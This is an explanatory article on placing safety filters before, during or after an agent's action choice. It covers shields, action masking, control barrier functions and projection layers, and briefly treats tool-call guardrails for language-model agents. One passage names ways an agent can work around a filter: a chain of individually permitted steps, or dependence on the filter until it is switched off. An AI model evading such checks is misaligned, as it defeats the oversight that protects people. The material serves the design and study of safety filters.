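# Placing safety filters before, during or after an agent's action selection

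## What does it mean to put a safety filter before, during or after an agent's choice?

A safety filter restricts, corrects or refuses an agent's actions so that unsafe ones never take effect. Engineers fit these filters to drones, cars and walking robots, and developers now fit them to agents built on language models, which can send messages and run code. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines a safety filter as an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and changes the intended action when that action could lead to a catastrophic failure. Because the filter is separate from the part of the system that pursues the task, a designer has to decide where to put it. The filter can reduce the options before the agent chooses, work inside the computation that produces the choice, or check the choice before the agent acts on it.

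### The loop of observation, choice, action and reward

Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a task by trial and error. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a package without hitting anything. At each step, the drone observes its position and chooses a move. The environment, which includes the wind and any other aircraft, then determines the drone's new position and returns a reward, a number that scores the step.

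An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. It may specify one action for each situation or assign probabilities to several. The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A car's position alone would therefore be a poor choice of state, because where the car will be in a second also depends on its speed.

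Training aims at the return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Many algorithms also train a critic, which estimates the return to expect from a state or an action, and they adjust the policy (the "actor") towards actions with high estimated returns. A safety filter may replace the chosen action with another, and the critic then has to estimate the value of an action that never took effect.

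An agent that learns by trial and error takes actions whose consequences it does not yet know, and some of those actions will be harmful. Designers can subtract reward for harmful actions, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this gives no assurance that the agent will avoid them, even once it has finished exploring and is making the best decisions it can.

### Why a filter has to look ahead

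A filter that checked only whether the next action causes an accident would fail to prevent many accidents. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from the edge, and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its braking rate, which is 400 / 10, or 40 metres. It takes one decision per second. If it holds its speed for the next second, it will still be on solid ground, but it will be 25 metres from the edge and need 40 to stop. If it brakes fully instead, it will cover 17.5 metres and slow to 15 metres per second. It will then have 27.5 metres left and need 22.5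 of them to stop.

Hsu and colleagues call the set of unacceptable states, such as the car being over the edge, the failure set. The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions can avoid failure forever. A car 25 metres from the edge at full speed has not failed, but it has left the safe set. In control theory, the defining property of a safe set is controlled invariance. A set Ω is controlled-invariant if there is a policy π whose action π(x), taken from any state x in Ω, keeps the system in Ω. If Ω also contains no failure states, a system that starts in Ω can avoid failure indefinitely, and nobody has to check every future step. Researchers in formal methods reach the same idea through a game between the agent and a hostile environment, in which the "winning region" is the set of states from which the agent can always win.

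*Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the idea to conversation, where an assistant's reply can look harmless but lead to an accident. In its hypothetical example, a filter changes the reply to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Finding a safe set is easy, since a parked robot stays in one, but Hsu and colleagues note that the robot's buyer may be dissatisfied. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. Designers therefore want a large safe set, ideally the largest one that exists.

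The safe action set contains the actions that, in the present state, keep the system inside the safe set. For the car at 45 metres, these are all braking rates from about 3.6 metres per second squared up to the maximum of 5. Gentler braking is not in the safe action set, even though the car would still be on the road a second later.

Both sets depend on a model of the environment and on how much risk the designer accepts. A strict version requires safety against every disturbance within stated bounds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) also supports a looser version, in which an action counts as safe if its risk stays under a threshold. The risk is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. One of the paper's code examples sets the threshold at 5 per cent over 15 steps.

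A filter also needs a fallback, the action or controller that takes over when the filter rejects the proposed action. This may be braking for a car or landing for a drone. Control engineers often set stricter requirements for the fallback. For example, *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) requires a backup policy that can bring the system from a surrounding region into a known safe region within a fixed time, without leaving the permitted states, and then keep it there.

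A backup policy is useful even when it never takes over. A filter can simulate the next step of the agent's plan followed by the backup, and allow the step only if the backup would still succeed. If the check fails at the next step, the system can switch to the backup, because the previous check already showed that it works from there. Hsu and colleagues argue that every safety filter relies on a backup in this way, whether or not its designer specified one. For the car, the backup is full braking, and the safe set is the set of states from which full braking is enough.

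Sometimes no safe action remains, for instance because the model was wrong or a gust was stronger than assumed. Pranger and Könighofer's filter then allows only the least risky actions, which is sensible but no longer guarantees safety.

The ideal is a least restrictive filter, which intervenes only when the proposed action would take the agent outside the largest possible safe set. Hsu and colleagues show that such a filter exists in principle and that its designer needs no knowledge of the task. They also say that computing it is infeasible for most robots of practical interest, so working filters use smaller safe sets and intervene more often than necessary.

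### The three placements

The placements differ in what the filter receives and what it returns. For example, a robot at the top of a staircase can move forward, left or back. Moving forward sends it down the stairs, and the other two moves are safe. Its policy, trained to reach a spot beyond the stairs, gives forward a probability of 0.6, left 0.3 and back 0.1.

A filter before the choice receives the state and returns a set of allowed actions. Pranger and Könighofer write this as a function from states to subsets of actions, σ: S → 2^A. For the robot, the function returns {left, back}, and the agent chooses between those two. The common method is action masking, in which the program sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. The robot now goes left with probability 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 and back with 0.25. The filter's output would be the same for an agent that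 gave forward a probability of zero. These filters are often shields, which a program computes in advance from a formal specification and a model of the environment.

A filter after the choice is a function σ: S × A → A that takes the state and one proposed action and returns the action to execute, which may differ from the proposed one. If the robot proposes left or back, the filter passes the move unchanged. If it proposes forward, the filter has to substitute a safe move, and the set of safe moves does not determine which one to use. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds a shield that acts after the choice from one that acts before it, by picking one action from the allowed set. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), also treats the choice of substitute as a further design decision. Suppose the filter substitutes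 the safe move nearest in direction to the proposed one, and that move is left. Over many visits to the staircase, the robot will go left 90 per cent of the time and back 10 per cent, whereas the mask gave 75 and 25 per cent with the same policy and safe action set.

A filter during the choice receives the state and the agent's unfinished choice, and returns a modified version of that choice. The unfinished choice may be a list of scores, a probability distribution, or a number that a neural network computes before its output. For the robot, the filter could receive a distribution with 0.6 on forward, 0.3 on left and 0.1 on the third move. It could shift the weight on forward to left and return 0, 0.9, 0.1. The robot then draws its move from this new distribution.

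The executed moves come out exactly as they did with the filter after the choice, which raises the question of whether the distinction is real. It is, but it shows up in training. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of using one and the same filter. The filter is a projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. (For the car near the cliff, a proposal not to brake at all would become braking at about 3.6 metres per second squared.)

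In the first arrangement, the projection is treated as part of the environment. The robot proposes going forward but receives the reward for going left, and the learning algorithm must learn the filter's effect from experience. In the second, the projection is the last layer of the policy. The training signal passes back through it, so each update accounts for how the filter responds to a small change in the proposal. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable values are the same in both arrangements, but the arrangements differ in how well an agent learns to reach them. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of its safe set, can supply the constraints for either arrangement.

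Two tests are enough to classify most doubtful cases. If the filter's output does not depend on what the agent was inclined to do, the filter comes before the choice, even when the program applies the mask in the last lines of the policy's code. If the output does depend on it, the filter comes after the choice when there was already a finished action for it to work on, and during the choice otherwise.

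### One vocabulary for several fields

The literature uses other names, some of them misleading. Alshiekh and colleagues called the two placements of a shield preemptive and post-posed, which later authors shortened to pre-shield and post-shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classifies masking as preemptive, and both replacement and projection as post-posed. It has no separate category for a projection built into the policy.

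Papers on language-model agents define "pre" and "post" by when an action runs, rather than when the agent chooses it. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes pre-execution guardrails that decide whether a proposed call should proceed. These guardrails act before the call runs but after the agent has chosen it. For example, the "Pre-execution Safety Guard" in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the complete proposed call, with the original request and up to 20 earlier steps, and returns allow or block. By the two questions above, it is a tool-call gate, a filter after the choice. A block ends the run, so the fallback is to stop. Post-execution checks inspect records and side effects once the call has run. They can help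 people repair damage, but they are not safety filters, because the action has already taken effect.

Control engineers call a filter "in the loop" if it acts while the system is learning or running, whether it wraps the agent or sits inside it. Both of Markgraf and colleagues' arrangements are in the loop. Even "preempt" doesn't always mean acting before the agent chooses. Hsu and colleagues use it for overriding an action that the agent has already proposed, which would be called post-posed in a shielding paper.

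| Term in the literature | Field | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Preemptive shield, pre-shield, action masking | Formal methods, reinforcement learning | Before |
| Post-posed shield, post-shield, action replacement | Formal methods, reinforcement learning | After |
| Projection as a layer of the policy ("safe policy") | Reinforcement learning | During |
| Projection as part of the environment ("safe environment") | Reinforcement learning | After |
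| Filter in the loop | Control engineering | During or after |
| Pre-execution guardrail | Language-model agents | After |
| Post-execution verification | Language-model agents | None: the action has already run |

### Four tests for comparing placements

The first test is the guarantee, which means asking whether a proof that the system stays in its safe set still holds with a real agent attached, and what that proof assumes. The second is performance, which includes the return the agent gives up, the effect on learning, the computing time and practical fit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a filter after the choice is generally easy to add but can confuse learning when the reward is for a different action from the one the agent picked, whereas a filter before the choice needs a learning algorithm that accepts an action mask.

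Transparency concerns what people can find out about the agent's intentions. If the filter acts after the choice, a log can record that the robot proposed going forward but went left. Under a mask, the robot never proposes going forward, so there is no such proposal to log. The last test is how well the filter resists being worked around. An agent may reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each pass the filter, or it may come to depend on the filter and head for the stairs once somebody switches it off.

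## How does a filter remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses?

Alshiekh and colleagues set out the standard way to compute a preemptive shield from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment.

Their worked example is a hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve to keep the heater's energy use low, but it isn't told how energy use depends on the water level. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out at all times. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

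### The specification and the model

The specification is a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and X means "at the next time step". With steps of one second, the formula for the tank is:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The first line keeps the water between its limits. The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed a second later to stay closed for two more seconds. The last line applies the same rule to opening.

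The method only handles safety properties, which are properties whose violation always occurs within finitely many steps and cannot be undone. "The tank is eventually full" is not a safety property, because a half-empty tank may still fill up. A program can translate any safety formula into an automaton, which is a set of states and transitions. The automaton follows events step by step and enters an error state as soon as they violate the formula. For the valve rule, it only has to track the valve's current position and how long the valve has been there.

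The model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, can be much simpler than the environment itself. It leaves out energy use, which doesn't affect whether the tank overflows, and it lists what can happen next without giving probabilities. The only strict requirement is that it covers everything the real tank can do, though it may also include events that never occur.

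### The game and its winning region

The program combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between the agent and the environment. Each state of the game pairs an automaton state with an abstraction state, such as "valve open for two seconds so far, 96 litres". The agent sets the valve, the environment determines the flow of water, and the agent loses if the automaton enters its error state.

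The tank's game has 602 states. Six valve histories (open or closed, for one second, two seconds, or longer) times 100 whole-litre levels would account for 600. The other two are the error state and a "paradise" state, which stands for any course of events the abstraction rules out.

To find the winning region, the program starts with every state except the error state. It then removes each state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set, and repeats this until no such states are left. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this takes time proportional to the size of the game.

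Suppose the tank is nearly full, at 98 litres, and the valve has been open for two seconds. Closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and keeping it open for a third second could bring the level to 100. Either action can fail, so the program removes this state. In the next round, it checks the state where the level is 96 litres and the valve has been open for one second. The valve has to stay open here too, and a second of full inflow with no outflow would lead to the state the program just removed, so it removes this one as well.

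Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the valve has been closed for a while. If the agent opens the valve, the level could be 96 a second later, which is outside the winning region. Keeping it closed is safe, so the current state is in the winning region even though "open" is not a safe action there. If the agent instead opens the valve at 93 litres, the level rises by at most 2 litres a second and reaches no more than 99 after three seconds, when the valve may close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, the highest whole-number level from which the tank is sure to stay below 100.

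The shield's output is the set of all actions whose next state lies in the winning region W:

λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here g is the game's current state, l is the latest observation, and δ gives the game's next state after action a. The paper gives two of the resulting limits for the tank, no opening above 93 and no closing below 4. The same arithmetic gives the other limits.

| Valve so far | Level (litres) | Only safe action | Reason |
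|---|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 94 to 99 | Close | Three open seconds could add 6 litres |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 98 or 99 | Close | One more open second could add 2 litres |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 1 to 3 | Open | Three closed seconds could drain 3 litres |
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 1 | Open | One more closed second could drain 1 litre |
| Either position for less than 3 seconds | Any | No change | The three-second rule |

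In all other winning states, the agent may choose either action. The list of allowed actions can differ even at the same water level. At 95 litres, a valve that has long been closed must stay closed, one that opened a second ago must stay open, and one that has been open for three seconds may be left open or closed. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner receives the shield's state along with the environment's. Without it, the agent's options would change for reasons it couldn't observe. For simpler specifications, such as limits on the level alone, the environment's state can be enough.

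The winning region is controlled-invariant, meaning that every state in it has at least one action that keeps the agent inside. The shield permits only such actions, so an agent that starts in the region always has a permitted action and never reaches the error state, provided that the real environment behaves as the abstraction allows.

If the environment does not match the shield's model, the game moves to the paradise state, where the agent has won by definition and the shield allows every action. A broken valve that let in 5 litres in one second would have this effect. Alshiekh and colleagues reason that a shield only has to work in environments that match its model. In their university lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice". A cautious designer could have the shield switch to a fallback instead.

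### Why the shield removes no more than it has to

Alshiekh and colleagues want a shield to ensure safety with "minimum interference", which means that it forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety. A shield that allowed only one action in each state could be perfectly safe, but it would leave the agent with nothing to learn.

Their proof takes any action that the shield has removed and constructs an environment in which the shield had to remove it. They turn the abstraction into a Markov decision process by giving equal probability to every next state it permits. This environment fits everything the agent has observed so far, so it could be the real one. The shield removed the action because, after it, the environment could force a violation of the safety property. Any such violation takes finitely many steps, and every finite sequence of permitted events has a probability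 above zero in the constructed environment. The removed action would therefore leave some chance of a violation whatever the agent did next, so a shield that has to be safe in every environment matching the abstraction cannot allow it.

However, the result depends on the abstraction. If the tank's real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 litres would raise the level to 98.5 at most, but the shield would still forbid it. The shield also forbids an action whether its chance of causing an overflow is high or one in a billion.

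### Masking the output of a neural network

A neural network that picks from a fixed set of actions usually computes a score, or logit, for each one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the usual way to mask forbidden actions. The program replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a large negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying softmax.

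Suppose the network gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the shield forbids the first. The masked probabilities are 0 (to within rounding), 0.6 and 0.4, so the second action is still one and a half times as likely as the third. The definition in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) adds a default policy for cases where no action is safe.

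The mask also changes what the network learns. Policy-gradient algorithms raise the logit of an action that led to a high return and lower the others. For a return of 1, the gradient is 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action's logit, and minus the action's probability for every other logit. If the agent chose the second action, the gradients without a mask would be −0.5, +0.7 and −0.2. With the mask they are 0, +0.4 and −0.4, so the update doesn't change the forbidden action's logit.

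Huang and Ontañón prove that the theory behind the algorithm still holds even though the mask comes from outside the network. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the result is the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. A programmer can easily get this wrong by drawing the action from the masked probabilities but computing the update from the original ones. When Huang and Ontañón tried this, the policy changed far more from one update to the next than in their other experiments.

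Algorithms that estimate the value of each action need the mask in two places, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains. The agent must choose the best safe action, and the training target must use the value of the best safe action in the next state. Suppose the next state has a forbidden action worth 10 and a safe one worth 4. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the target should be 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. Without the second mask, the target would be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, a value the agent can never obtain.

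A designer could instead let the agent try the forbidden actions in a simulator and subtract reward each time. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can also make an action less likely where the agent needs it. For example, an agent walks down a corridor to a staircase, where it has to use the action "descend". The action is useless in the corridor, so training there keeps lowering its probability. Because the network uses the same parameters for both places, the probability also falls at the staircase, before the agent has ever been there. The paper proves, for networks whose logits are linear in shared features, that this probability is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K adds up the effect of all updates so far. With ten actions and K = 3, it has dropped from 0.1 to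 0.005 or less. Masking prevents this because training in the corridor no longer produces any update for "descend".

### Continuous actions

A program can check three actions one by one, but it cannot do this for a braking rate that can take any value from 0 to 5 metres per second squared. It has to compute the range of safe values and then restrict the policy to that range.

This is manageable when the action is a single number. The car that was 45 metres from the cliff had to brake at a rate between about 3.6 and 5. Suppose its policy draws the braking rate from a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. About a quarter of that distribution lies in the safe range. The mask sets the probability density to zero outside that range and multiplies it by about four inside. The calculation is harder when the agent chooses several linked actions, such as the thrusts of a drone's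 rotors. The safe set is then a many-sided shape, and finding how much of the distribution lies inside it means computing an integral for which there is generally no formula.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* proposed the first continuous mask, which avoids the integral by shrinking the full range of actions to fit the safe range. This method requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre. It would not work for the car, because the midpoint of the car's full range, 2.5, is not a safe braking rate.

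*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to any convex safe set whose centre and boundary a program can compute. (In a convex set, the straight line between any two points stays inside.) Its "ray mask" pulls each action towards the centre of the safe set, in proportion to how much room there is in that direction. For the car, the centre is 4.3, so a proposal of 0 becomes 3.6 and a proposal of 2.5 becomes about 4. The mask also moves actions that were already safe, so 4 becomes about 4.25. It is a borderline case between acting before and after the choice, because it works on an action the policy has already drawn. Stolz and colleagues show that the policy gradient is the same whether we count the mask as part of the policy or of the environment.

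The "generator mask" changes what the network outputs. It describes the safe set as a centre plus a fixed number of arrows, each of which the agent can scale by a factor from −1 to 1. The network chooses the factors, and any combination gives a safe action. The "distributional mask" cuts off the probability distribution at the edge of the safe set, which is the direct counterpart of masking a list. To draw an action from what remains, the program takes a random walk inside the set. On a simulated walking robot with six action dimensions, this made the computation about 170 times slower than with no mask.

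Stolz and colleagues also could not compute how the integral in the distributional mask changes as the network learns, so they treated it as a constant, which can push training in the wrong direction. In the car example, the underlying distribution has a mean braking rate of 3, but truncation raises the average to about 4.1. If a rate of 3.8 turns out well, training should lower the underlying mean to make rates like 3.8 more common. The simplified update raises it instead, because 3.8 is above 3.

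Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, therefore estimate the integral. They fit one box inside the safe set and another around it, since boxes do have an exact formula. In two tasks where an agent steers around obstacles, learning failed with the simplified update and succeeded with the estimates. Results for stabilising a drone were mixed. They also speed up sampling by drawing from the original distribution up to 100 times and starting the random walk only if no draw is safe. Their method extends to safe sets made of separate pieces, as when a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but can't go straight ahead. It first picks a piece according to that piece's share of the probability, then draws an action from it.

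### What the method requires in practice

The learner has to accept a mask. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* names two widely used algorithms with masked versions, proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning. A finished controller that returns a single action has no scores to mask, so it would need a post-posed shield.

The shield also has to be built, and Alechina and Logan point out that its size and the time to compute it can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Alshiekh and colleagues built their shields in two seconds or less in the cases they timed, but their formulas were short and their models small. With continuous actions, the program usually has to compute a new safe set in every state, which Stolz and colleagues describe as a major challenge in practice.

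The filter has to check every action before the agent chooses, including those the agent would never have picked. Huang and Ontañón cite a count of 1,837,080 possible actions in the video game Dota 2. At a millisecond each, these checks would take about half an hour per decision. Checking only a few actions is not a good solution because, according to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an agent with so few options cannot learn properly.

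Splitting an action into parts shortens the list, but the filter can then miss some invalid actions. In the strategy game that Huang and Ontañón used, an order has eight parts, such as a unit, a type of action and a direction. On their largest map, these parts can form about 3 billion orders, but the network needs only 1,188 scores because it picks each part separately. The researchers masked two of the eight parts, and the agent could still issue invalid orders. This did little harm in a game, but a safety filter with the same gap would let unsafe actions through.

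The mask must also be available at every step after training, because forbidden actions produce no updates and the network does not learn to recognise them. Zabounidis and colleagues added a second output that predicts which actions are valid. An agent using these predictions scored 43.2, compared with 43.9 using the true mask. But a predicted mask can be wrong, so the shield's proof no longer applies to it.

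## How does a filter work inside the choice itself?

A mask for continuous actions has to describe the whole set of safe actions in every state, while a projection only has to find the safe action nearest to the one the policy produced. Engineers often compute the projection with a control barrier function, and the calculation can run inside the policy's neural network.

### The barrier condition

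A control barrier function, h, gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The robot is safe as long as h never falls below zero.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s by Nagumo, which says that a system stays inside its set exactly when h is not falling anywhere on the edge. This gives a controller no guidance on the way to the edge. Some later methods required that h never fall at all, which would stop a robot 2 metres from a wall from ever getting closer. The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero:

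ḣ ≥ −αh

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that the designer sets. (Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of h in place of αh, provided they are zero when h is zero.)

To see why this keeps the system safe, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at the rate e^(αt)(ḣ + αh), and the condition makes this zero or more. The product therefore never drops below its starting value, h(0), which means that

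h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt)

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there.

Suppose the robot is 2 metres from the wall and α is 0.5 per second. If it drives towards the wall at speed v, then ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ 0.5 × 2, or 1 metre per second. At a distance of 1 metre, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. A robot that always drives at the limit will be 1.21 metres from the wall after one second, 0.74 after two and 0.16 after five. With α = 2, it could start at 4 metres per second and would slow down much later.

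The condition also helps if a gust or a modelling error pushes the system out of the safe set. Outside the set, h is negative, so −αh is positive and h has to rise, which brings the system back. Ames and colleagues also report the converse, that if some controller can keep a system inside a closed and bounded set, then h satisfies a condition of this kind on that set, under mild assumptions about h.

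The proof assumes that the controller adjusts its command continuously. Real controllers decide at intervals, and Hsu and colleagues show that α must then be less than 1 divided by the interval. The robot with α = 0.5 must therefore decide more often than once every two seconds. If it decided every three seconds, it could set off at the permitted 1 metre per second and hit the wall before its next decision.

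### Finding the closest safe command

For many machines, engineers can write the state's rate of change as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

where u is the command, f(x) is how the state would change without it, and g(x) is the command's effect. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u, where ∇h is the gradient of h. In any given state, everything here except u is a known number, so the barrier condition is a linear inequality in the command. The filter looks for the command closest to the one the task controller wants:

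minimise ½‖u − u_task‖²
subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh(x)

This is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints, and the filter solves it at every control step. With one barrier and no limits on the command, a formula gives the solution. If u_task satisfies the constraint, the filter returns it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves it perpendicular to the boundary of the permitted commands, just far enough to satisfy the constraint.

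If a robot that can also move sideways gets a command of 3 metres per second towards the wall and 2 along it, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 1. It leaves the sideways speed at 2 because moving along the wall doesn't change the robot's distance from it.

A program can enforce several barriers at once. Ames and colleagues describe a simulated two-legged robot that crosses stepping stones. One barrier keeps its swinging foot inside a large circle and another keeps it outside a smaller one, so the foot lands on the next stone. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers control barrier functions on the VISTA F-16 jet.

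Engineers can also put the task into the program. Ames and colleagues add a function V that measures how far the system is from its goal, and a second constraint that makes V shrink. The solver may relax this constraint for a penalty, but not the barrier constraint. In their cruise-control example, which they tested on a small wheeled robot, the goal is the driver's chosen speed. The barrier is the distance to the vehicle ahead minus the product of a minimum time gap and the robot's speed. If the two conflict, the robot departs from the chosen speed to keep the gap. This is a filter during the choice because the solver applies the safety constraint before any proposed action exists.

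### Weak brakes and indirect commands

Distance works as a barrier for the robot because the robot can change its speed at once. It doesn't work for the car near the cliff, because the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 metres per second squared. Ames and colleagues show how to build a barrier for such systems from a backup manoeuvre. The barrier's value h in a given state is the smallest margin that would occur if the backup took over from that state.

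With full braking as the backup, the car's barrier h is its distance from the edge minus its stopping distance, v²/10. At 45 metres and 20 metres per second, h is 45 − 40 = 5. If the car brakes at a rate b, then ḣ = −v + vb/5. With α = 0.5, the condition ḣ ≥ −αh becomes −20 + 4b ≥ −2.5, so the car has to brake at about 4.4 metres per second squared or more.

That is stricter than necessary, because any rate from about 3.6 upwards was in the safe action set. The barrier limits how fast the car may use up its 5 metres of margin, so it intervenes before it has to. Raising α to just under 1, the most that one decision per second allows, lowers the required rate to about 3.75. The extra caution makes the driving smoother. Hsu and colleagues note that a filter that waits until the last moment to switch to its fallback can make a machine jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe set.

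Another difficulty arises when the command is an acceleration or a force. The distance to the wall changes at a rate of −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the basic condition puts no limit on the command. Ames and colleagues solve this by applying the condition twice. For the robot, they would define a second quantity, ν = ḣ + 0.5h, and require ν̇ ≥ −0.5ν. Some algebra turns this into a limit on the acceleration a towards the wall, at distance d:

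a ≤ 0.25d − v

At 2 metres and 0.8 metres per second, the acceleration a can be at most −0.3, so the robot must already be braking. The robot must also start with ν at or above zero, which at 2 metres means a speed of at most 1 metre per second.

All of this requires a valid barrier, which Hsu and colleagues say is often hard to find. The backup method requires calculating how the smallest margin changes with each state variable, which takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. Other researchers have searched for barriers among polynomials or learned them from expert demonstrations, but existing methods scale poorly to complex robots.

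### Action aliasing

When the robot is 2 metres from the wall, the filter reduces proposed speeds of 1.5, 3 and 10 metres per second to 1 metre per second. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. All three proposals lead to the same next position and reward, so a learning agent has no evidence that 1.5 was nearly right and 10 was far off.

The aliases of a safe action lie in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For the robot that can also move sideways, the filter changes both (3, 2) and (10, 2) to (1, 2), where the first number is the speed towards the wall and the second is the sideways speed. It changes (3, 4) to (1, 4), so the agent can still learn about its sideways speed. In a corner, where a second wall also limits the sideways speed to 1, the filter changes (3, 2), (10, 5) and (1.5, 40) to (1, 1), and the agent learns nothing about either speed.

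### One calculation, two positions

A designer can apply this projection after the choice, by wrapping it around the environment, or during the choice, by making it the last layer of the policy. The second option requires a way to pass the training signal back through the quadratic program. *OptNet* (2017) provided one with a network layer whose output is the solution of an optimisation problem.

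Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, built such a layer for an industrial robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Its collision constraint has the same form as the barrier condition. Once the arm is close to an obstacle, the speed of approach may not exceed a set multiple of the remaining margin. Their layer was differentiable, but they left training through it to future work. Instead, they compared ways of using its corrections in simulation:

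| What the learning algorithm used | Episodes to reach an average reward of 700 |
|---|---|
| No filter | 5,350 |
| Proposed actions, with the filter as part of the environment | 4,950 |
| Corrected actions only | Never reached |
| Proposed actions with a penalty for violations, then corrected actions | 3,250 |

The three filtered agents had no collisions in training, while the unfiltered agent did not effectively learn to avoid them. Pham and colleagues suggest that learning from corrections alone failed because the corrected actions were too far from those the policy was likely to propose. The best-performing method combined a penalty with a second update, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

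Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, made the layer much simpler. Before the main training, the agent takes random actions for 1,000 episodes, and a small neural network learns how each action changes a safety signal, such as the distance to a wall. The model is linear in the action:

next signal ≈ current signal + g(s)·a

where s is the state, a the action and g(s) the network's output. If at most one limit matters at a time, the nearest safe action again has a formula, which takes three lines of code. Dalal and colleagues say that calling it a "layer" is only a matter of words, since the same calculation could follow any controller with continuous actions.

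They tested the layer in four simulated tasks, two with a ball that had to follow a target and two with a spaceship that had to reach one without touching the walls. Over ten training runs per task, the agents with the layer never broke a limit. Agents that had no layer but lost reward near the walls broke limits in a significant share of episodes, whatever the width of the penalised zone. In the spaceship tasks, only the agents with the layer learned to reach the target. This was partly because touching a wall ended the episode, so the other agents had few chances to find the target.

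The absence of violations was observed in experiments but not proved. The model is learned, and it only looks one step ahead. In barrier terms, the constraint lets the agent use up its remaining margin in a single step, which is the extreme case where α equals 1 divided by the interval. A spaceship with momentum has to react earlier, so the researchers placed the limits slightly inside the real walls.

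### Why the best achievable values are the same

Markgraf and colleagues base their proof on the fact that the wrapper and the policy layer run the same steps in the same order. Two agents with the same network parameters, one using the wrapper and the other the policy layer, therefore act the same way and earn the same average return.

It remains to show that the best policy in one arrangement is also the best in the other. Suppose that some policy with a layer earned more than the best policy with a wrapper. Every action it executes is safe, and a projection leaves safe actions unchanged. An agent with a wrapper could therefore propose the same actions and earn as much, which contradicts the assumption. The proof requires that every state have at least one safe action and that the safe actions form a convex set, so that only one of them is nearest to any proposal.

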